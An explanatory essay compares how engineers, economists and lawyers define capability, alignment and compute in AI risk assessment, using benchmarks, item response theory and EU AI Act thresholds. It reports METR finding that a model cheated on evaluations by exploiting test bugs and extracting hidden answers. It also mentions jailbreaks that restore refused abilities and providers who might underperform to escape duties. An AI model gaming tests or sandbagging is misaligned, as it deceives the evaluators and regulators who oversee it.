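# How computer science, economics and law define capability, alignment and compute in AI risk assessment

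## Why three fields use the same words differently

AI risk assessment means identifying the harms that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause, estimating how likely and how severe they are, and deciding what to do about them. Developers do it before they release a system, governments when they draft rules, and outside researchers to check on both. Computer scientists test what systems do, economists estimate the effects on output, work and incentives, and lawyers work out who owes which duty to whom. Roughly, "capability" is what a system can do, "alignment" is whether it acts as it should, and "compute" is the computing resources behind it, but the three fields often use these words to mean different things.

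Risk management is older than AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in dividing it into five stages. Planning sets the scope and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Identification lists the sources of risk and the events that could follow from them, analysis estimates consequences and likelihood, and evaluation compares the estimates with the criteria. Mitigation then reduces the risk until it meets the criteria. Risk assessment is the part of this cycle that identifies, evaluates and reports the risks of a particular system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) says that people often confuse risk assessment with risk management. It also distinguishes a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, from a risk, which adds a severity and a probability.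 In its example, the hazard is a language model whose text carries a bias that harms some groups, and the risk is that hazard with a severity of "critical" and a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten.

Even "risk" has more than one meaning here. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A product launch that might double a company's revenue and could not hurt anyone carries risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51.

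### One sentence, three readings

A policy memo might include the sentence "Capability is rising faster than alignment, so models above a compute threshold need review." Here, a threshold is the value of a measure above which a duty applies.

An engineer takes "capability" to mean scores on tests, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. She takes "alignment" to mean how reliably the model does what its developers or users intended. Alignment requires different tests, and she may wonder how anyone compared the rates of progress in capability and alignment when the scores share no unit. To her, "compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and "review" means more testing.

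An economist reads the same line as a claim about production. A system is capable if it can do a job more cheaply than the next best method, so a model that tops every test has little capability in his sense if no firm finds it worth using. He associates "alignment" with his field's old problem of getting an agent to act in its employer's interest when the two want different things and the employer cannot watch everything. To him, compute is an input with a price. A threshold on it works somewhat like a tax on large models, and he expects companies to train models just below it.

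The lawyer starts with "need review" at the end of the sentence, because it sounds like a duty. She asks who must carry out the review and what happens if they don't. The threshold determines which companies have the duty, so she also asks whose operations count when one company trains a model and another trains it further. Whether capability is rising matters less to her, unless the statute makes the duty depend on it. She looks for a legal standard that "alignment" might correspond to, such as reasonable care, but finds none in the memo.

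All three might sign the memo and discover a year later that they had agreed to different things.

These readings are sketches, and people within one field differ too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that "alignment" can refer to one particular user or to the values of society at large, and that "AI security" can mean protecting systems from hackers or the consequences of advanced AI for national security. Still, some of the variation follows the fields, because each has its own methods. As *A Frame for Communication Control* (2025) describes them, scientists use mathematical models and observation to show how systems work, economists use statistical models and observation to show how prices work and what disrupts them, and legal theorists explain how norms become legitimate and what they mean. The central claim of *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026)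 is that a word developed around one field's methods keeps their assumptions when another field adopts it. The paper adds that people usually don't notice these assumptions. Ordinary words can cause the same trouble. In an example from *Reciprocal Collaboration* (2026), a social scientist may use "tool" to mean a method or a framework, while a programmer would think of software.

### Kinds of definition

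Some disputes over definitions arise because the parties are trying to do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds of definition, each with its own standard of success. A descriptive definition sets out what a word already means, so a case that it gets wrong counts against it. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning and makes no claim about earlier use. If a researcher writes "by compute I shall mean the number of operations in training", critics can object that her choice is unhelpful, but they can't refute her by showing that chip buyers use the word for hardware. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for a kind between these two, which keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest for some purpose. Many definitions in AI research look like explications, and a reader who takes one for a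 report of common usage will think it wrong where it departs from that usage, even if the writer departed from it deliberately.

An operational definition states the procedure for deciding whether a term applies. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose favourite example was length. We measure a room with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light's round trip. Bridgman concluded in 1927 that two procedures define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. He allowed a shared name if the procedures give the same numbers wherever both work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) records that philosophers came to reject the strong form of the doctrine, which holds that a concept is nothing more than its measuring procedure. Bridgman's caution about shared names is still useful in AI, where two tests of "reasoning" may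 rank the same models in opposite orders.

Legal definitions, unlike those in computer science and economics, create rights and obligations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review by Matthijs Maas, sorts them by how they treat a word's everyday meaning. Some mark its limits, some extend it to things it would not normally cover, some exclude particular readings, and others mix these methods. Courts in many countries fall back on the everyday meaning when a statute leaves a term undefined, so a judge may read an undefined term such as "frontier AI" in a way that no specialist would recognise.

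Terms also change meaning over time, often without announcement, which is called terminological drift. In safety engineering, for example, Khlaaf explains that "safety" means keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings, including the harm it may do while working exactly as specified. Some AI researchers came to use the word for preventing accidents, and others for steering systems towards human values. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) adds that "AI safety" has at times meant the whole subject of AI risk, including security. Because a statute fixes a word's meaning on the day it passes, specialists' usage then drifts away from the legal definition.

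### Verbal and substantive disputes

A purely verbal dispute is one that would disappear if the parties used their words in the same sense. *Verbal disputes*, a teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of two teachers who argue over who is the best student in the school. One means the student with the highest average and the other means the student with the most A grades. They may agree about every student's marks. A substantive dispute concerns facts, forecasts, causes or values, and it remains even after the parties agree on what their words mean.

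It is often hard to tell whether a dispute is verbal or substantive, since people can use a word well without being able to define it. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test that does not require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state at least part of their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new disagreement is not itself about words, the original dispute had substance. If they find that they agree on everything they can still put into words, it was probably verbal.

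Suppose the engineer claims that capability is rising fast and the economist denies it. If neither may use the word "capability," the engineer can say, "This year's models solve twice as many of the test problems as last year's." The economist can say, "Firms that use these models produce hardly more per worker than they did a year ago." If each accepts the other's sentence, they may have nothing left to argue about. But the economist might add, "Better test scores won't raise output in the next five years either." If the engineer thinks they will, the two disagree about the future, and no definition can settle that. Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal when it combines a difference over words with a disagreement about facts. He also requires that the remaining disagreement be part of the original one, so that settling it would help to settle the first question, because two people could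 always find something new to argue about.

For questions of the form "What is X?" he recommends replacing the word with numbered versions. For example, capability-1 could be the test score and capability-2 the effect on output. The parties can then stop arguing over which one is capability and ask what each is useful for. They might ask which better predicts misuse, or which a regulator could measure before a model's release.

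Chalmers describes three limits to the test. Its result applies only to the two speakers tested, because two other people could argue over the same sentence and disagree about the facts. People barred from using "alignment" may also continue the same dispute using "values", in which case the remedy is to ban that word too and repeat the test. Finally, some words may be too basic to replace. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, but they could still matter for alignment, since part of that argument is about what a system ought to do.

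The same reasoning applies to false agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. The signatories of the memo are in that position. False agreement is harder to notice than open disagreement because nobody complains.

Verbal disputes can still matter. Chalmers says that whether an act counts as murder is in one sense a question about a word, and a great deal depends on the answer. A company and a regulator can agree on every fact about a model and still fight for years over whether it is a "frontier model", because the label determines whether the company has a duty. People also argue about how a word ought to be used because of what it leads others to do, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Joseph Gottlieb's "Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness"* reports Gottlieb's suggestion that one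 long debate over consciousness may be a negotiation of this kind, purely verbal but well worth having.

### One word, several purposes

Maas's review, the fullest inventory of terms in this area, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including about twenty definitions of "artificial general intelligence". Maas asks what people want a definition for, not which one is correct, and finds three purposes. The technological purpose is to build AI, which calls for definitions of the research field, its long-range goal and the steps towards that goal. The sociotechnical purpose is to study AI's effects on the world, including the political economy of inputs such as compute and labour. The regulatory purpose is to specify what a law applies to. These purposes match computer science, economics and law only roughly, since economists advise on statutes and engineers write safety policies.

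The definitions in his appendices show how much the purposes differ. One defines advanced AI by its form, as a system with the broad intelligence of a human being. An economic definition of "transformative AI" requires software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. The European Union's legal definition of a "high-risk AI system" depends on whether the system is a product that needs an outside assessment or a safety component of one. A fairly simple program could meet the European definition and fall far short of the other two.

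The term "frontier model" shows why one definition may not suit every purpose. Maas finds three ways to define it. The first, a compute threshold, lets a developer know before training whether a model will cross it. But compute is a proxy for the dangerous abilities that worry regulators, and it may not track them closely. The thresholds also differ by a factor of fifty, from 2 × 10^24 FLOP in one definition to 10^26 in another. The second, comparison with the most capable existing models, keeps the term up to date, but a model that can do serious harm drops out of the category once better ones appear. This could suit a historian of the technology, but not a company that has to know its duties in advance. The third, a list of dangerous capabilities, comes closest to the actual concern, but it depends on tests that can detect or predict those capabilities, and such tests are hard to build.

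Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal definition stops matching its goal. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", a term that anyone could check. But the term left a loophole, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could put nuclear weapons in space without strictly putting them in orbit.

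The review offers little on alignment because Maas deliberately leaves out terms for desirable kinds of AI, including "aligned AI". Its long list of definitions is evidence that usage varies, but not that people misunderstand one another, since they can follow one another if the context makes clear which definition is meant.

### Three views of the problem

People disagree about how much it would help if everyone used these words in the same way. They give three answers, and Maas's review contains material relevant to each.

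On one view, shared definitions would remove much of the disagreement. Khlaaf argues that the lack of common basic terms has led AI developers to treat a system as safe because it does what they intended, when a safety engineer would still ask whom the intended behaviour might hurt. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among its proposals for cost-effectiveness, arguing that without one, funders, researchers and officials work in isolation from each other. The philosopher Chalmers believes that many disputes disappear, or shrink to a smaller and clearer question, once the parties clarify their terms. If this view is right, people's judgements about risk should converge when they learn each other's definitions, and glossaries should be worth the effort.

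Others hold that the disagreement is mostly substantive. People differ over how fast AI will improve, whether tests predict behaviour in use, and which harms are worth accepting, and a glossary would not settle any of these questions. On this view, experts should remain almost as far apart even with shared definitions. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of AI risk management into missing scientific consensus, conflict with established frameworks, and poor implementation. They have no separate category for vocabulary, although they did not design the scheme to measure how much it contributes. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* attributes a significant part of the failures of AI governance to the wrong vocabulary, but it also holds that new words on top of old assumptions would repeat the old errors. Its main case is Microsoft's response to a system that went astray in long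 sessions, and it concedes that nobody can show the company would have made different engineering decisions if it had described the behaviour in other terms.

The remaining view is that some vagueness is useful. Maas observes that people still argue about where "the environment" begins and ends, yet environmental policy functions anyway. An unsettled term such as "artificial general intelligence" lets the public debate a goal that companies openly pursue before specialists agree on what it is. Legislators also have reason to avoid precise definitions early in a technology's life, when they know little about its effects and could write a mistake into law. Maas cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who says a good legal definition should be both precise and flexible, which are hard to achieve together. A vague term also lets people with different aims support the same text, but their disagreement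 emerges when an official has to apply the term to a particular model.

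## What counts as a capability

The evidence an official needs to decide whether a model is "capable" depends on the definition, and the same model can look strong under one definition and ordinary under another. Computer scientists use at least three: the model's score on a test, what it would do under good conditions if it attempted the task, and an underlying ability estimated from many results. Economists ask what work the model does and at what price. European Union law compares the model with the most advanced ones on record.

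### The score on a test

The simplest definition equates a capability with a result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. By this definition, a model that solves 80 of 100 programming problems has a programming capability of 80%. Engineers like such scores because anyone can repeat the test and use it to compare models. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what a reader needs to know to interpret a score, including the task, the exact version of the model, the prompts and the marking method. The list also includes the "operational context", meaning the settings, the tools, the limits on text or attempts, and sometimes the hardware. Changing any part of this context can change the score even if the model stays the same.

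Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a score on its own gives little information about a system. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but if all the tasks were trivial, neither is much good. Two systems that both score 99% may still differ in ability if the test has no tasks hard enough to separate them. Burden also raises the case of a chess program that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur. Its average result over many games could be excellent and still be a poor guide to the next one.

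Models now reach the top of many benchmarks, so equal scores are common. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked for remaining differences in the transcripts, the records of what each model wrote and did during a test. It found that transcripts from saturated benchmarks still contained signs of capability, and that comparing transcripts in pairs was the best way to find them. In some domains, these signs appeared in the model's reasoning and tool use but not in its messages. Two models with the same score may therefore differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

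*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more "capability slices", which are groups of test items with similar conditions. This definition relies on test results but does not tie a capability to any one benchmark. A single wrong answer does not count as a weakness, since an ambiguous question or a program that misread the answer could explain it.

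### What a model would do if it tried

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. An exam result can misrepresent what a student knows if she is ill or copies her answers. Similarly, a model may fail a problem in one wording and solve it in another, although its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are the same both times.

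The conditional account of capability, which Burden credits to Harding and Sharadin, makes this distinction part of the definition. A model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do X. It counts as trying if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which does not imply that it has intentions.

One way to check an explanation of a model's answer is to change the question. Suppose a model answers "12" to "What is 5 + 7?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 8 replaces 7, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. Suppose the prompt also contains the instruction "Answer 12 whatever I ask." The model will probably answer 12 for any pair of numbers, so the best explanation is that it is repeating a number on request, and its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

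To apply the account, an evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts. The model has the capability if its remaining outputs reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. This procedure handles two cases in which a raw score is misleading. A model that memorised a benchmark's answers during training scores well on the benchmark but fails on new questions. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests scores badly on a test of, say, writing malicious software, but may still be able to write it. The usual training against harmful answers makes attempts rarer but not much worse, and users can often restore them with a clever prompt or a little further training.

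The account has weaknesses. Outsiders see little of how a commercial model works, so they can disagree about what best explains its output. If the model attempts only a handful of the tasks, success on those shows little. If training stopped the model from ever trying to write malicious software, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it could no longer write such software.

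Evaluators use capability elicitation because a model's performance on a test can fall short of its competence. They put solved examples in the prompt, tell the model to reason step by step, give it tools, or train it further for a short time, so that the test shows the most it can do. If they do this carelessly, they may report that a model lacks a capability it has. Anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to look for the maximum, because a determined attacker will look for it too. Someone who only wants to rank models can use a standard setup, although it may suit some models better than others.

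### An ability behind the scores

Burden favours what he calls capability-oriented evaluation, which treats scores as evidence of something that nobody can observe directly. In his running example of a set of mazes, a performance report might give the percentage that a system solved, such as 70%, and a capability report the largest size that it reliably solves, such as 20 by 20 squares. Adding more large mazes to the set lowers the percentage but doesn't change the maximum size. The maximum size also helps predict how the system will do on mazes outside the test, and Burden considers prediction a core purpose of evaluation.

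Item response theory makes this idea exact. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and many AI researchers now use it. It assigns each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In a common form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

where a expresses how strongly the question depends on the ability. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. Evaluators see only right and wrong answers, and they look for the values of θ, a and b that fit those answers best.

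*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for deciding which models count as "general-purpose" under EU law. The method would use annotated levels of demand to measure a model's capabilities in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and composition, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

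An estimate of hidden ability can be wrong if the test suits one kind of test-taker and not another. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test designed for people. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, so the score would not be a useful measure of its intelligence. Likewise, a reasoning test that works for students may measure something else in a language model. Burden accepts that "reasoning" and "navigation" are constructs, ideas that scientists posit to explain what they observe, and points out that gravity is one too. He asks for evidence that a construct predicts something before anyone relies on it.

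### Stating the theory

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), that every evaluation assumes some theory of capability and that most evaluators leave theirs unstated. They contrast general-purpose models with a program that detects a rare disease. Everyone knows what that program is for and can see that plain accuracy is a bad measure, because a program that always answers "healthy" would nearly always be right. There is no such agreement about what a general-purpose model is for. A single question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may require memory, language skill and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score doesn't show which improved.

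Jo and Wilson describe five theories, all of which come from the study of human test-takers:

- Classical test theory equates capability with the average score and treats departures from it as random error. Nearly all published AI results assume it.
- Item response theory infers a hidden ability, as above.
- Cognitive diagnosis estimates which skills the test-taker has mastered. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, and the theory allows for slips and lucky guesses.
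- Bayesian skill networks add that some skills depend on others.
- Response-time theories also count how long an answer takes. For AI, whose speed depends on hardware and network delays, Jo and Wilson suggest counting the reasoning or computation that the model spends.

None of these fits AI without changes, because they rely on errors being random and cancelling out over many questions. A language model's errors often depend on the wording, the settings or the earlier conversation, and adding more questions in the same style won't remove them. Benchmarks usually phrase each question only one way, and the same team writes all the questions, so evaluators can't separate the effect of the team's style from the model's ability. They can reduce the problem by rewording each question several times.

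Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters by giving seven open models eight tasks, with many rewordings, and analysing the answers in four ways. Average scores and estimated abilities mostly put the models in the same order, but one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. The two analyses by skill produced different estimates of social reasoning. Under cognitive diagnosis, poor answers on a film recommendation task could only mean weak social reasoning. Under the skill network, they could also mean a lack of world knowledge, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. The tasks were simple, and Jo and Wilson chose the map of skills themselves, but the results suggest that the choice of theory matters more for describing what a model can do than for ranking models.

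Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks relate to skills, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion would still hold under another theory. Some object that engineers need quick, simple scores to improve their systems. Jo and Wilson accept such scores, but say that people reuse them in claims about progress or safety without checking the assumptions. Others object that a benchmark only has to predict how a system will behave in use. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction is the final test, but think evaluators also need to know what their scores do and do not predict.

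### One model, three time horizons

The choice of definition can change a published figure by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, measures a model's capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running. The method resembles item response theory, with human working time as the difficulty.

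When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts.

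| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, at 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Over 270 hours would be nearly seven working weeks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

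The three ways of treating cheating roughly follow different ideas of capability. Counting it as success means accepting whatever the marking program accepts, while counting it as failure requires the model to do the task within the rules. Discarding the attempts is close to applying the conditional account, if the best explanation of the model's behaviour is that it was trying to pass the marking program and not to solve the task. Discarding them also widened the interval, because it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks.

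METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. The 11.3-hour figure therefore reflects the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. An engineer might treat the cheating as a matter of alignment and leave it out of the capability figure. But finding a hidden flaw in a test environment also takes skill, which someone worried about hacking would want to measure.

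The length of task a model can complete also depends on the success rate required. In the formula for item response theory, a model has an even chance of success where aθ equals b, and an 80% chance where b is lower by about 1.39 (ln 4). Suppose that each doubling of a task's length raises its difficulty, b, by 0.5. The 80% horizon is then about 2.8 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

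The success rate a model needs depends on its use. A manager who checks all the work may accept 50%, while a bank that lets a model make payments would find even 80% far too low. An attacker may need a much lower rate. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Its effect is clear on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The model gets no instructions and has to explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan what to do (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

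ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at $19,000. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter preserves the state of the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

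The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and were about 3.66 times as fast.

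OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard setup understated its models' capabilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the company's claim that memory between steps greatly affects scores on this benchmark.

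The choice of figure for Astra's capability depends partly on what counts as Astra. If the model is only its parameters, both harnesses are test conditions, and its capability under the conditional account would be its score in the harness where it does best, here 99.9%. Someone comparing developers needs the same harness for all of them, so 62.7% is the appropriate figure. A customer who gets OpenAI's memory features with the model may care more about the 99.9%.

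Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise.

### Work done at a cost

The economist from the policy memo could accept all these results and still want to know whether anyone gets useful work from the model at a price worth paying. Carro and colleagues deliberately leave this question out of "capability evaluation" by excluding studies of a system's effects in use. Such studies typically give people the system's help and measure the difference it makes. The economist would consider them the best evidence of capability.

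A model's test score alone doesn't determine how capable it is in the economist's sense, which also depends on costs. Suppose a worker costs w for a task, an attempt by the model costs c, and checking the result costs v. If the model fails, the worker does the task. With a success rate of p, using the model costs c + v + (1 − p)w on average, which is less than w only if c + v is less than pw. If the worker costs $100, an attempt $5 and a check $20, the model saves money when it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If the check costs $60, it has to succeed more than 65% of the time. A cheaper way to check results would therefore make the model more capable in the economist's sense without changing its test score.

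Jobs also combine several abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates systems' abilities on eight dimensions to judge which tasks they suit. That judgment depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, or whether the weakest ability limits the result. In simulations, this assumption also affected how well the method recovered abilities that the researchers had set in advance. The average error for "information integration and control" was 0.42 when abilities were assumed to compensate fully for one another, and 0.26 when the weakest ability was assumed to limit the result most strongly. A profile of this kind shows only whether a system suits a task, and its output at work may differ.

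Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases, the versions of software that developers publish, by only 30%. Without getting the facts wrong, an engineer could cite the 180% as proof of rising capability, and an economist could cite the 30% as proof that the gains are modest.

The gap may exist because writing code is only part of the work, and someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding took 36% of the work on a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, with the rest unchanged, releases would rise by 30%, because 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) is about 1.30. This arithmetic fits the two figures, but it doesn't prove the explanation. Developers may also write more code for each release, or start projects they never finish.

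The 180% and 30% figures may not describe the same developers, because "as much as 180%" is the top of a range. A release count also doesn't measure value, since one release may have a million users and another none.

### A legal category that moves

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition does not specify a task or a score. Having these capabilities is one of the grounds for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the provider of a model classified this way must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

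The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, regulators should adjust this threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Annex XIII lists criteria for the Commission to consider when designating a model, including its number of parameters, its training data and its types of input and output. The Annex refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in the main rule, so the law also allows for a meaning of capability closer to the economist's.

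In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) show how an authority could turn the definition into a procedure. The Commission's research centre published the study, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They put the results of more than 30 models on a common scale and use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. In their worked example, the authority would express a model's result on each of four benchmarks as a fraction of 1, multiply each fraction by its weight in the table, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

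| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | very hard expert questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | programming | 1.98 |

The authority then chooses a reference model it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The study's example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sets the threshold at 0.99. To save money, a provider could stop testing early if a model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, because the model would not count as having high-impact capabilities. Statistics can rank models, but choosing the reference model is a matter of law and policy, as the study acknowledges.

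Because the definition is relative, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify only simple prompts and a few basic tools, enough to show how models differ, rather than the best possible elicitation. Since a provider might try to score badly to escape the duties, they propose that if the authority gets much better results with the methods the provider claims to have used, the authority's results should count. They also expect that fear of looking weak to customers would deter some providers. Without such a check, the word "recorded" would favour a provider that tests its models badly, since a capability that nobody has elicited isn't on record.

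The frontier moves, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. Maas noted that under comparative definitions of "frontier model", an unchanged model can drop out of the category, and any duties that depend only on the category then lapse. The updates would build this effect into the procedure. Conversely, even if every model were harmless, the most advanced ones would still count as having high-impact capabilities.

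The score also has a ceiling of 4.90, which a model reaches with perfect results on all four benchmarks. As the best models approach that ceiling, their scores no longer distinguish them. The authority then has to choose harder benchmarks, and scores from different editions of the test are no longer comparable.

A relative definition keeps the number of regulated models manageable and directs attention to the newest ones, whose behaviour people know least about. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Algorithms keep improving, so a fixed amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of capability for long. But a relative rule gives little information about the total danger once many models can do serious harm.

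Developers' safety frameworks, which are company policies that link precautions to what a model can do, often use fixed capability thresholds instead. A competitor's new model cannot change a fixed threshold, although the developer can rewrite its own policy. Someone still has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, often from indirect evidence. For example, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR's time horizon figures were not robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its post, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

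### One model under all three senses

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron, which finds security flaws in software. With a plain prompt, it finds 30% of the flaws testers planted in a set of programs. With better tools and a better prompt, it finds 65%, including flaws in programs written after its training ended, so it has not simply memorised them.

The engineer concludes that Heron has the capability and that 30% understated it. She uses "capability" to mean what someone could do with Heron if they made a serious effort. To find out whether Heron could attack a real network, she would have to test it on a realistic one. She still doesn't know whether anyone will use the capability.

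The economist compares Heron with an analyst whom a software firm pays $400 to find a flaw. An attempt by Heron costs $20, but the firm would have to spend $300 checking the result, so Heron would need to succeed more than 80% of the time to save money. Heron succeeds 65% of the time, so the firm doesn't use it. A criminal who can check a suspected flaw automatically for $5 spends only $25 per attempt. If a flaw is also worth $400 to him, he needs a success rate of just over 6%. In the economist's sense, Heron is useful to the criminal but not yet to the firm. The economist uses this sense to work out who will use the model, how widely, and with what effect on output and harm.

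The lawyer needs Heron's results on general tests, which are 80% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MATH-level-5 and 92% on HumanEval. The formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues gives a score of about 2.22. If the authority had adopted their procedure with GPT-4o as the reference, Heron would have high-impact capabilities, although none of the four tests measures how well it finds security flaws. The legal sense determines who has to assess and reduce the risk, and from what date. If the authority later raised the threshold to 2.5, Heron would no longer have high-impact capabilities in the legal sense, although it would find as many flaws as before.

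## What counts as alignment

Alignment is a relation, so a claim that a system is aligned is incomplete until the speaker says what it is aligned with. Heron, the invented model that finds security flaws, works as well for the criminal as for the software firm. When the criminal uses it, it is aligned with his instructions but not with the interests of the people he robs. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, ask anyone who uses the word what has to align and with what. They find three main answers among AI researchers, while economists and lawyers have their own.

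### Three concepts among AI researchers

| Concept | What has to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | behaviour that people can measure on a task | the developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | a system in use, together with its setting | an outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | the outcomes that a very advanced AI system works towards | outcomes that leave humans in control |

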